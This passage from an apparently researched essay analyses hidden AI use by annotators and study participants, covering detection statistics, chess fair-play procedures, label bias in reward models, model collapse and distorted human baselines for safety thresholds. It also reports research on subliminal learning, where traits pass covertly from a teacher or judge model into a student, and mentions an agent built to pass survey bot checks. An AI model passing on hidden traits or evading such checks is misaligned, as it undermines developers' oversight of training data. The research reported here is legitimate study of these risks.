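The difference helps explain why FIDE sets a higher threshold for games played in person. Honest players reach a z-score of 4.25 about once in 100,000 performances. If every cheater reached it, the odds that a player with that score had cheated would be about 1,900 to 1 online but only 9 to 1 in person. If every cheater reached FIDE's in-person threshold of 5, the in-person odds at that score would be about 350 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. But many cheaters never reach 5, and if only one in ten did, the odds would drop to about 35 to 1.

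Regan (2023), in *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, asks what it means to have statistical confidence about an event that can't be repeated, such as whether a particular person cheated. A z-score shows only how rarely honest play looks this unusual. To reach a verdict, an official also needs to estimate what share of the people with such a score are guilty, which requires a base rate and a detection rate.

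### Cleaning data and accusing people

Suppose a company tests 1,000 workers with a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%. The results depend heavily on how many workers used AI:

| | 2% used AI | 30% used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aided workers | 20 | 300 |
| Aided workers flagged | 12 | 180 |
| Honest workers flagged | 10 | 7 |
| Share of flagged workers who used AI | 55% | 96% |
| Aided share after removing everyone flagged | 0.8% | 15% |

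At a base rate of 2%, the test is good enough for cleaning the data. If the company removes the work of everyone flagged, it loses the work of 10 of the 980 honest people and cuts the aided share by more than half. But if it also dismissed everyone flagged, nearly half of the people dismissed would be innocent.

When 30% of workers are aided, a flag is much stronger evidence, but the 96% chance that it is correct is still below the 99% certainty FIDE aims for, and seven honest people would lose their work. The data would also remain heavily contaminated, because the test misses 120 aided workers. To get the aided share down to 5%, the test would have to catch about 88% of all aided workers. The filter would still help with majority votes. If the company randomly assigned five workers to each item and all the aided ones copied the same chatbot, they would be the majority on about 16% of items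 before filtering and 2.6% afterwards.

At low base rates, the share of flagged people who actually used AI is also very sensitive to the false positive rate. Some detectors wrongly flag non-native writers more often than others. If this test flagged 5% of honest second-language writers and 2% of the group used AI, only about 20% of those flagged would have used it. A flag would then be much weaker evidence against them than against their colleagues.

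How certain a company needs to be depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. If P is the probability that someone used AI, acting makes sense when:

P / (1 − P) > cost of acting against an honest person / cost of not acting against an aided one

Suppose replacing a label costs $5, and leaving a label copied from an AI in the data does $20 of damage. The company should then replace any label with more than a 25% chance of being copied, because the expected damage from leaving it is more than $5. If the company considers dismissing an honest worker 99 times as bad as keeping one who used AI, it should dismiss a worker only when it is more than 99% sure the worker used AI.

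Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers about how they treated both the workers and the data. Of the 44 who had seen AI-generated responses, 17 said they had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers and 13 had taken no action against workers. Twelve said they had kept suspect responses but labelled them, and 11 had set them aside for separate analysis. Velutharambath and colleagues question the ethics of penalising workers on unreliable signals.

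They also recommend that researchers publish their exclusion rules and compare their results before and after filtering. A change in the results is hard to interpret, however, because filtering doesn't remove honest people at random. A test that flags agreement with a model removes the honest annotators who agree with that model most, and the aided workers it misses are mostly those who copied selectively or edited what they copied.

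### Combining several pieces of evidence

An investigator can combine different kinds of evidence using likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio is how often a piece of evidence appears among aided people, divided by how often it appears among honest ones. A flag from the test above has a ratio of 0.60 / 0.01, or 60. If the pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply:

odds after = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

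At a base rate of 2%, the odds before the test are 2 to 98, or about 0.02. The flag raises them to about 1.2, which is the 55% probability in the table. Suppose the page's log also shows a long paste from outside, and that such pastes appear in the logs of 50% of aided workers and 5% of honest ones. This ratio of 10 raises the odds to about 12 and the probability to 92%.

The same calculation applies to evidence of honesty. If the log shows no such paste, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.95, or 0.53, and the probability falls from 55% to 39%. An investigator who opens the log only to confirm a suspicion may overlook this reduction.

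Multiplying the ratios gives the wrong answer when the evidence isn't independent. Suppose the company runs a second detector, also with a 60% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, and it flags the same worker. Multiplying 60 by 60 raises the probability of AI use from 2% to 98.7%. But both detectors may react to the same plain, predictable prose. Suppose that, among workers flagged by the first detector, the second also flags 50% of the honest ones and 90% of those who used AI. Its flag then has a ratio of only 0.90 / 0.50, or 1.8. The correct probability of AI use is 69%, so the chance that the worker is innocent is 31% rather than about 1%.

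Adding z-scores causes the same problem. Chess investigators divide the sum of two scores by √2, which is correct only if the scores are independent. If the scores correlate at r among honest players, the correct divisor is √(2 + 2r). With a correlation of 0.5, two scores of 3.5 combine to 4.04, rather than the 4.95 that dividing by √2 gives. Honest players reach a correctly combined score of 4.04 about 70 times as often as one of 4.95.

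Clues that seem unrelated can also have a common cause. An experienced annotator who reuses a template will work fast, repeat phrases and format every answer the same way. A reviewer might count these as three separate signs of AI use, though the template explains all of them. Asking a colleague to read the same answers doesn't add independent evidence, because the template may mislead both readers.

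### The contractors dismissed from OpenAI projects

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. Cox spoke to three anonymous contractors and obtained internal documents. According to one document, OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time" and that doing so is the surest way to be fired quickly.

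Some contractors review other contractors' work for signs of AI use, including repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. A document instructs them not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. It also tells them not to explain their suspicions to the person they are reviewing, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

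Banning detectors doesn't necessarily protect honest contractors, because human reviewers can wrongly flag more of them than a detector would. GPTZero has a false positive rate of only about 1–2% on unedited human writing, while one of Russell and colleagues' five experienced readers had a rate of 12%. If 2% of contractors used AI, and reviewers caught all of them but also flagged 12% of the honest ones, only about one in seven flagged contractors would be guilty.

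Judging the overall pattern is good advice, because many answers provide more evidence than one. But without a fixed list of clues, reviewers can keep looking until they find something suspicious. If each of 20 independent clues appears in 5% of honest people's work, about 64% of honest people would show at least one clue, and about 26% would show two or more.

Reviewers also need to find out when they are wrong. One contractor told Cox that people often post examples in Slack channels and ask whether they are AI-generated, and the answer is usually yes. This doesn't show that the reviewers are accurate, since people mostly post work they already suspect and rarely learn who wrote it. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The dismissal was apparently correct, but a few confessions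 can't show how many honest people the reviewers flag.

### Secrecy and the right to answer

The case for keeping tests secret is strongest when a clue is easy to remove. Suppose a punctuation habit appears in 60% of aided work and 5% of honest work, a likelihood ratio of 12. If nine in ten AI users learn to remove it, the ratio falls to 1.2. Even if 30% of people used AI, about two-thirds of those whose work still showed the clue would be honest. Knowing the tests can also help people evade more sophisticated methods. One expert used such knowledge to build a survey agent that passed all 12 checks.

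However, a secret clue is useful only until people learn about it. Overuse of the em dash is already a well-known sign of AI writing, and Cox's article names it. Reviewers who still rely on it may mostly flag people who like dashes.

A contractor who hears only that their work lacks authenticity can't offer an innocent explanation, such as having dictated their answers, reused a template or followed a guideline that required certain phrases. The company also misses explanations that could show which of its clues produce false alarms.

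Some tests need much less secrecy than others. Regan's method and FIDE's thresholds are public, and a player who knows them can avoid detection mainly by cheating less often. A conference that hides a random phrase in each paper can show a reviewer the phrase afterwards, because the next paper will contain a different one. If a test depends on secret clues, a company could show the contractor the suspicious answers, times and pasted text without explaining its general rules. It could also let someone outside the project examine all the evidence.

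### Accusations and appeals in chess

FIDE requires investigations to be confidential because a public accusation can do lasting damage even if nobody proves it. In July 2026, FIDE announced that its ethics commission had banned Vladimir Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over public statements about David Navara, Daniel Naroditsky and other players. The commission found that the statements exposed the players to unjustified reputational and psychological harm. It dismissed several other charges, including some relating to honesty. It did not rule on whether Kramnik's statistical method was valid, and said it couldn't fully assess the method because he had not fully disclosed it.

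Naroditsky, who denied cheating, said in his last livestream that whenever he started doing well, people assumed "the worst of intentions" (Brown, 2026, *Chess federation suspends former world champion*). He died in October 2025, aged 29, and a toxicology report attributed his death to an abnormal heartbeat caused by an accidental overdose. Kramnik called the death a tragedy and said that attempts to link him to it had no factual basis. He also appealed the ban to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December, according to RIA Novosti (2026, *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*).

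FIDE separates investigating a player from judging them. Under FIDE's *FPL Procedural Rules Final 2022* (2023), an investigative panel can dismiss a complaint if its members unanimously find no cheating or too little evidence. Otherwise the panel reports to the Fair Play Commission, which votes on whether to send the case to the ethics commission for judgment. FIDE's *Annex 7.8.2* requires the Fair Play Commission to prove its case to a standard between the balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a high enough z-score shifts the burden to the player. In the Kramnik case, the parties had 21 days to appeal to another chamber of the ethics commission.

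These safeguards take time. According to a timeline published by Chessdom, the appeal chamber gave its final decision in August 2025 on Kirill Shevchenko's alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship, more than ten months after the event. Regan has also chosen not to make the full statistical test available on demand at tournaments, to prevent a rush to judgment.

Online platforms act faster and allow appeals afterwards. Chess.com closes an account as soon as it finds a violation, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. According to a reply in its forum thread *Getting an account back*, staff review a closure more deeply on appeal, and their decision is final. Lichess' *Appeal* page directs banned players to a form that also tells them the general reason for the ban, such as manipulating their rating. Players can then respond to that reason without learning how the platform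 detected the violation.

### What data companies offer

Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for AI training. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. It also said it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, so it may not rely on human reviewers alone. But in its statement, Mercor doesn't explain what counts as confirmation or mention any chance to respond or appeal. It may have such a procedure, but contractors can't judge its fairness from this description.

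Academic researchers rarely ask the worker either. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, only 7 of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-generated responses confronted a worker about them.

Data companies could use a much quicker process than a FIDE case. They could stop assigning new work, quarantine the suspect labels and pay for completed work while they investigate. They could also invite the annotator to label a fresh set of items on video, so that an honest person could clear their name without the company revealing any secret criteria.

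For example, suppose an annotator's labels match a model 90% of the time, compared with 65% for typical honest annotators. If the annotator really agrees with the model that often, they should match it on about 45 of 50 supervised items. Someone who had been copying every label, and whose own judgment matches the model 65% of the time, would average about 33 matches and reach 45 less than once in 10,000 sessions. The session would do little to detect someone who copied only a fifth of their labels, because their usual match rate would be 70%, too close to 65% for 50 items to reveal the difference.

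## What hidden AI labels do to training on human feedback

Some labels copied from AI remain after a company filters its data, and the reward model learns from them. How much harm they do depends on whether they differ from people's own labels at random or in a consistent direction.

### Why copying is worse than random clicking

Most reward models, like the one behind InstructGPT, turn a gap in reward into a probability with a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

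P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Training minimises the reward model's average loss over the labels. The loss for each label is −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen response has a much higher reward than the rejected one. Suppose many pairs each contain a brief answer (A) and a long one full of headings (B), and a share p of the labels favour A. The average loss on these pairs is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) equals p. With enough data, the reward model therefore reproduces the share of labels for A, whether people or AI chose them.

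If a share ε of the labels comes from an AI model and the rest from people, that share is:

p_learned = (1 − ε) × p_human + ε × p_model

For example, people might prefer a brief answer to a long one 55% of the time, and the AI model only 20% of the time. If a fraction ε of the labels come from the AI model, the learned preference for the brief answer is 0.55 − 0.35ε. Once ε passes about 14%, this falls below 50% and the reward model scores the long answer higher, although most people prefer the brief one.

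Random clicks favour A half the time, so they pull the learned preference towards 50% but never past it:

| Share of labels affected | Learned preference for A, random clicking | Learned preference for A, copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 55% |
| 8% | 54.6% | 52.2% |
| 20% | 54.0% | 48.0% |
| 35% | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 37.5% |

A company can overcome random clicking by buying more labels. With 100 labels, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a true preference of 53.3% is easy to miss. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is half a point, so the preference is clear. But if 35% of the labels are copied from an AI, collecting 10,000 only makes the company more confident, wrongly, that people prefer the long answer.

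When people prefer A and the model prefers B, copying reverses the preference in the labels only if the share of copied labels exceeds (p_human − 0.5) / (p_human − p_model), where p_human and p_model are the rates at which people and the model choose A. That threshold is 50% if people choose A 80% of the time and the model 20%. If the model also prefers A, copying can't reverse the preference but can exaggerate it. For example, if people choose A 55% of the time and 35% of labels are copied from a model that chooses A 95% of the time, A wins 69% of the labels. Reversals are therefore most likely where people are nearly evenly split and the model strongly prefers the other option.

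Methods for finding careless annotators may miss people who copy their labels from AI. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and assumes that careless users choose between them at random. It counts users as attentive if they tend to favour the stronger model. Someone who copied a chatbot's verdicts would probably favour the stronger model too, and so be counted as attentive.

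### How much error a reward model tolerates

Random errors in preference labels do surprisingly little damage. One experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in a set of human preferences and trained reward models on the results. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. A 10% swap has the same average effect as random clicking on 20% of the comparisons, because half of random clicks match the honest answer. The average gap in reward between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

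Errors concentrated on close calls were much more harmful. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps erased nearly all of what the reward models had learned, while reversing them on the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Annotators are probably most likely to consult a chatbot on close calls, so this result is relevant to hidden AI help. But it is a worst case, because the experiment reversed every label on those pairs, and a chatbot would give the original label for many of them.

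The company may not notice the damage, because it usually tests a reward model on labels from the same annotators. In the example with 35% copying, a reward model that wrongly prefers long answers would match about 57% of the held-out labels, and one that correctly prefers brief answers would match 43%. The two models would match 45% and 55% of labels from unaided people. The company would choose the wrong reward model unless it had a test set labeled without AI help.

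Watching the scores during training doesn't reveal bad labels either. *Aligning to Illusions* trained a reward model on labels that were pure noise because half of them had been swapped, then used it to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each prompt. Its choices were no better than random, but the scores it gave them rose steadily as the number of responses increased.

### Where models' tastes differ from people's

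Copied labels cause a bias only if AI models have consistent preferences that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured such preferences by isolating one feature of a response at a time. The reward models and AI judges preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time. Across all the features tested, they disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons. The rate may well be lower for ordinary pairs of responses, since the study tested features that seemed likely to cause problems. The models' preferences also come partly from human labels, because the same features were unevenly distributed in the human preference data on which widely used reward models were trained.

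AI judges also tend to favour their own output and reward a style similar to their own. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the known faults of AI judges. An annotator working for a chatbot company may well consult that company's existing chatbot. If the annotator is comparing the company's new model with a competitor's, labels copied from the chatbot could make the new model look better than people find it. If both responses come from the new model, the copied label may favour whichever one sounds more like the old model, and training would preserve the old model's habits.

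These tastes don't necessarily cancel out when workers use different chatbots. In the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 agreed with each other (F1 = 0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people (0.47 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for Llama). Workers who copied different models would therefore still tend to make the same mistakes.

Hidden AI labels are especially likely to make minority views look rarer than they are, because AI models give less varied answers than people do. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), text from language models contains fewer rare or extreme outputs than human text. Suppose 30% of people find a joke offensive and a chatbot always calls it harmless. If 35% of labels are copied from the chatbot, the share of "offensive" labels falls to about 20%. A developer who keeps only the majority label would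 lose the minority view anyway, but one who wants to measure how divided people are would underestimate the disagreement.

Models can also make a rare view look common. In Schroeder and colleagues' unaided labels, only 4 of 200 conversation excerpts were marked as mentioning basing vaccine decisions on data. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the number rose to 19, which would have made a rare motive one of the most common in that category.

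### Second opinions

The formula also applies to annotators who read the responses before asking a chatbot. An annotator who switches to the chatbot's label in a random half of their disagreements with it changes the average label as much as one who copies half of their labels from it. ε is therefore larger than the share of workers who simply copy.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied when people accept an AI's errors. They asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures if they had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected than if they only had to flag the error. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

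When annotators only have to click on the better response, disagreeing with a chatbot takes no more effort than agreeing. But if they also have to give a written rationale, they can paste the chatbot's reasons when they agree with it and must write their own when they disagree. Companies request rationales partly to encourage careful work, but the requirement could make copying the chatbot's choice more attractive.

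A chatbot's suggestions can change what people believe as well as what they submit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which writing with a chatbot shifted people's opinions towards the ones it suggested. An annotator whose opinions have shifted this way may give AI-influenced labels even on items they label without consulting the chatbot.

Experts may be less likely to rely too much on AI advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found such overreliance and four that didn't. The evidence of overreliance was weakest among specialists doing tasks from their own work and strongest among crowd workers with no stake in the outcome. A company that hires doctors to judge medical answers may therefore see less overreliance than one that hires crowd workers, although expertise protects less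 on questions of taste.

### AI labels that developers choose

Developers deliberately use AI labels on a large scale, so the labels can't be ruinous in themselves. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, describe AI judges as one of two methods now used for much of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites studies in which models matched or beat crowd workers at identifying emotions or an author's stance, and others in which they did worse on hate speech and sarcasm.

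If crowd workers answer factual questions correctly 70% of the time and a chatbot does so 90% of the time, workers who copy 35% of their labels from the chatbot raise the share of correct labels to 77%. But a company that doesn't know which labels are copied can't limit copying to the questions where it helps.

Developers who use AI labels openly also control how the model produces them. Lambert reproduces a well-known set of instructions for an AI judge to ignore the order and length of the responses and not to favour certain assistants. An annotator who pastes in two responses and asks which is better probably gives no such instructions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers can also record the probability the model assigns to each verdict. If the model gives A a probability of 60%, the reward model can learn that the choice is close, whereas an annotator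 who copies the verdict records only that A won. Before replacing human annotators, developers can check the model with a statistical procedure such as the one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

Even open use of AI can replace human preferences without anyone intending it. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes cleaning preference data by having GPT-4o judge each pair, then removing or flipping the labels it disagrees with. Flipping all of them turns the dataset into GPT-4o's own labels. In the example where people prefer A 55% of the time and the model 20%, removing them instead would leave only 23% of the remaining labels favouring A, assuming the two sets of choices on each pair are otherwise independent. A company that cleaned its data this way to remove unreliable workers would, in this example, do more damage than 50% hidden copying.

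### The closest experiment

The most direct test would secretly replace a known share of human preference labels with a current chatbot's, train an assistant on the mixture and have unaided people judge the result. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) came closest in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, but they measured reward models, not assistants. They started with about 155,000 comparisons from Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, and had Gemini 3 Flash judge the same pairs. Gemini agreed with the users 68% of the time.

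They then trained a small reward model on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 of Gemini's labels for other pairs, or on both sets together. The human labels alone gave the best predictions on held-out data, and Gemini's labels alone gave poor ones. When the reward model treated all labels equally, training on both sets gave better predictions than Gemini's labels alone but no better than the human labels alone.

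This suggests that Gemini's labels differed from people's in a consistent way, since more than doubling the data should have helped if the differences were only noise. Gemini may not have reversed any preferences, because the experiment's error measure also penalises overconfidence. A judge that gives more uniform answers than people do would make the reward model overconfident even when the model scores the right response higher. AI labels also made up 71% of the mixture, whereas studies of crowd workers on Prolific suggest that 8% to 35% of their work is AI-aided.

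The result changed when the team learned a separate weight for each label. Their method calculates how a small change in each training label's weight would affect the finished model's error on a small, trusted set of comparisons. It then adjusts the weights to reduce that error and repeats. With these weights, the mixture did better than the human labels alone. Gemini's labels therefore contained useful information, but the reward model could benefit from it only after the harmful labels had lost most of their weight.

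### Repeated rounds of training

The effects of hidden copying could grow over time if annotators copy from a company's assistant and the company trains the assistant's successor on their labels. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of loop with generated text and images. They call the decline in quality when models train on earlier models' output "model collapse." *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

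*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such warnings are often overstated. They found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, and many experiments in which researchers threw away all the real data after each round, which developers don't do. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while another team saw it as evidence that keeping the real data and adding to it avoids collapse.

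Keeping some real data in the mixture appears to prevent the worst outcomes. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) reviews proofs of this for many simple kinds of model. It also proves that when several models learn from one another, errors stay under control if every model receives information from a reliable source, directly or through other models. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a contrary result in which collapse persists even with mixed data. The two findings are compatible if they define collapse differently, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

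A simple calculation suggests that whether fresh human preference labels correct an assistant's error depends on how the assistant chooses between responses. Suppose 35% of labels in every round come from the current assistant, which at first prefers response A to response B 20% of the time, and the rest come from people, who prefer A 55% of the time. If each new assistant chooses A exactly as often as its training labels did, the learned preference for A rises from 43% after the first round to 51%, 53.5% and 54.5% after the next three, so the error corrects itself. If each new assistant instead always chooses the response it has learned to prefer, it chooses B every time after the first round, and the learned preference for A then stays at 36%. In that case, human labels would correct the error only if less than 9% of labels came from the assistant.

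Real chatbots probably fall between these extremes, because their verdicts vary somewhat from run to run but less than people's do. No study has measured such a loop with hidden labels.

Copied demonstrations resemble the data studied in model-collapse research more closely than copied labels do. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that training an assistant on accumulated synthetic data can make it better at what it already does well and worse at what it does poorly. Average scores may hide this. Schaeffer and colleagues also regard the loss of rare kinds of data as a real threat, and warn that it could harm marginalised groups most.

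### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Copied labels might also transmit traits unrelated to the responses. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

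Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that takes less compute and trains only a small addition to them. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in only 13% without those instructions.

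Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later produced the effect without LoRA and also between different models, where it was much weaker. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the target animal than any control did, and their median increase was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student came from two different model families, 14% of students exceeded every control, and the median increase was 2.5 points.

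Under favourable conditions, preference labels alone can pass a trait from the model that gives them to the model trained on them. Magistrali and colleagues had a neutral student model write number sequences, and a judge model told to love a particular animal chose between them. Each sequence was scored by how much more probable those instructions made it for the judge. After training on these preferences, the student favoured lions more than a control model did on 96% of test questions and cats on 80%, but pandas on only 44%. When the judge instead had to state which of two sequences it preferred, as a chatbot would for an annotator, the instructions alone no longer passed on the preference for the animal.

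Kim and Choi tested the effect in reinforcement learning, where the student learned only from a judge's scores. They detected it in 17 of 48 combinations of model, animal and type of text, but it was typically tiny and rarely changed the animal the student named. They detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families. More worryingly, judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers influenced the student's answers in some settings.

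These results suggest that, when annotators secretly use AI, this effect is a smaller danger than the models' ordinary preferences. Annotators use various chatbots, ask them for a stated verdict and submit only which response won, all of which should weaken the effect. The risk is greatest when the chatbot is closely related to the model being trained. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), numerical labels for an unrelated task transferred part of the teacher model's preference for certain images to the student, but both started as the same model.

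### What disclosure changes

If a company knows which labels are AI-made, it can remove them. In the example with 10,000 labels, removing the 3,500 copied ones would leave 6,500 human labels, 55% of which favor A. This would get rid of a bias that more data could not fix, and would raise the standard error only from 0.5 to about 0.6 percentage points. The company could also keep the AI labels for factual questions, or compare them with the human labels to find where they disagree.

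Knowing only the total share of copied labels is much less useful. In principle, the company could recover the human preference by reversing the formula:

p_human = (p_learned − ε × p_model) / (1 − ε)

With a copying share of 35%, this correctly turns 42.75% back into 55%. If the company instead believed the copying share was 20%, it would get 48% and still wrongly conclude that people prefer the long answer. It would also have to guess which chatbots its annotators used and how often those chatbots prefer A.

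Driss and colleagues' weighting method works without information about where each label came from. When they added comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, ordinary training produced a worse reward model, and the learned weights restored its performance in almost all cases. They also proved, in a simplified mathematical setting, that even very small consistent errors in labels can leave a fault that persists after later training on a small clean dataset. Using the clean dataset to choose which of the original examples to train on removes the fault.

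However, the clean dataset must really be clean. If its annotators also copied from a chatbot, the method would give more weight to the copied labels in the rest of the data. One of the clean datasets used to set the weights had 3,000 comparisons, which would cost a company at least $3,000 at a dollar per label, and more if the annotators had to work under supervision.

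## What hidden AI help does to human baselines and controlled trials

Hidden AI help can also distort measurements of AI systems. If some people in a human baseline or a control arm secretly use AI, the model usually looks less capable or less helpful than it is.

### The error in a baseline

Suppose unaided people average 60 points on a test and people using a chatbot average 85. If a share c of the people in the baseline secretly use the chatbot, the measured baseline is:

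measured = (1 − c) × unaided + c × aided

A model that scores 70 is really 10 points ahead of unaided people, but its apparent lead shrinks as c rises:

| Share secretly using AI | Measured baseline | Model's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 10 |
| 10% | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 67.5 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 70 | 0 |
| 50% | 72.5 | −2.5 |

As with copied labels, reversing the formula recovers the unaided score:

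unaided = (measured − c × aided) / (1 − c)

With a measured baseline of 67.5 and 30% of participants using AI, this gives an unaided average of 60. The developer has to know that share accurately, and also how well people score with AI, which requires testing some of them with it. The result is the average for only the people who followed the rules. If the weakest participants were the ones who used a chatbot, that average is higher than the whole group would have scored unaided.

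Hidden AI help distorts some summaries of human performance more than it distorts the average. If a developer reports the best score among ten people and each has a 10% chance of having used AI, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them did. Hidden help also changes percentiles. A model that beats 94% of unaided experts would appear to beat only 85% if a tenth of the group secretly used AI and outscored it.

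The error reverses on tasks that chatbots do badly. If people solve a visual puzzle 95% of the time and a chatbot solves it 60% of the time, people who copy from the chatbot lower the baseline and make the model look better.

### The error in a trial

In a trial, hidden AI use in the control arm makes the two groups more alike. If AI raises scores by 20 points, and a quarter of the control arm uses it as effectively as the AI arm does, the measured gain is 15 points:

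measured gain = (1 − c) × true gain

Dividing 15 by 0.75 recovers the gain of 20. This correction assumes that the researchers know c, that everyone in the AI arm used AI, and that the secret users gained as much from it as the AI arm did. If the secret users gained only half as much, perhaps because they could use AI only at home, the measured gain would be 17.5 and the corrected gain would be too high, at 23.3. If only 90% of the AI arm used AI, the divisor should be 0.90 − 0.25, or 0.65. The simple correction estimates the gain for people who would obey a ban, which may differ from the gain for people who wouldn't.

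Removing the secret AI users from the data can make the error worse. Suppose half the people in each arm would score 80 unaided and half would score 40, and AI adds 20 points for everyone. The AI arm averages 80. In the control arm, half of the weaker people secretly use AI, so the arm averages 65 instead of 60. Keeping everyone gives a measured gain of 15 points, below the true 20. Excluding the secret users removes only weaker people from the control arm, which raises its average to 66.7 and lowers the measured gain to 13.3.

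The correction enlarges the margin of error by the same factor as the gain, so it doesn't make a weak result statistically significant. To make up for the lost precision, researchers need more participants, roughly in proportion to 1 / (1 − c)². When c is 25%, they need nearly 1.8 times as many.

### Safety thresholds

Some AI companies take stricter precautions when a model reaches a human level of ability or gives people enough help with something dangerous. According to a footnote in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both regarded a model as high-risk if it could automate the work of a junior AI researcher or help a malicious novice develop biological or chemical weapons.

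Hidden help delays the point at which a model crosses such a threshold. A model that scores 65 is above the true baseline of 60 in the first example but below the contaminated one of 67.5. Thresholds based on ratios are also affected. Suppose unaided novices average 20% on a weapons-planning task and novices with the model average 45%, which is 2.25 times as high. If 10% of the control arm secretly uses the model, its average rises to 22.5% and the ratio falls to 2. For a measured ratio M, the true ratio is:

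M × (1 − c) / (1 − cM)

In 2025 Anthropic ran a controlled trial of AI help with acquiring and planning bioweapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift ratios as 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. If 10% of the control arm had secretly used AI to full effect, the true ratios would have been 3.05 and 1.84. Nothing suggests that this happened, but some earlier trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants, and a single person secretly using AI would make up 10% of a control arm of ten.

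Hidden help could partly cancel the opposite error caused by poorly motivated participants, but a developer has no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size.

### METR's task times

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human baselines to measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), puts the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

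The human times come from contractors who average about five years of relevant experience. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. That request gives them a reason to use AI.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. METR recorded the contractors' screens and audio and discarded attempts that used AI tools the rules didn't allow. These checks are much stronger than asking people to confirm that they followed the rules, though a screen recording wouldn't show someone using AI on a phone.

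By contrast, people could use AI on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks that last eight hours each. The paper counts a model as successful on a task if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. AI help probably raised that average, which makes the test harder for the model and its time horizon shorter.

For the other tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful human times and fits this curve:

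P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the same function that reward models use to turn reward gaps into probabilities. The formula depends on h and t only through the difference between log h and log t, so if hidden help made every human time 20% shorter, every model's time horizon would also be 20% shorter.

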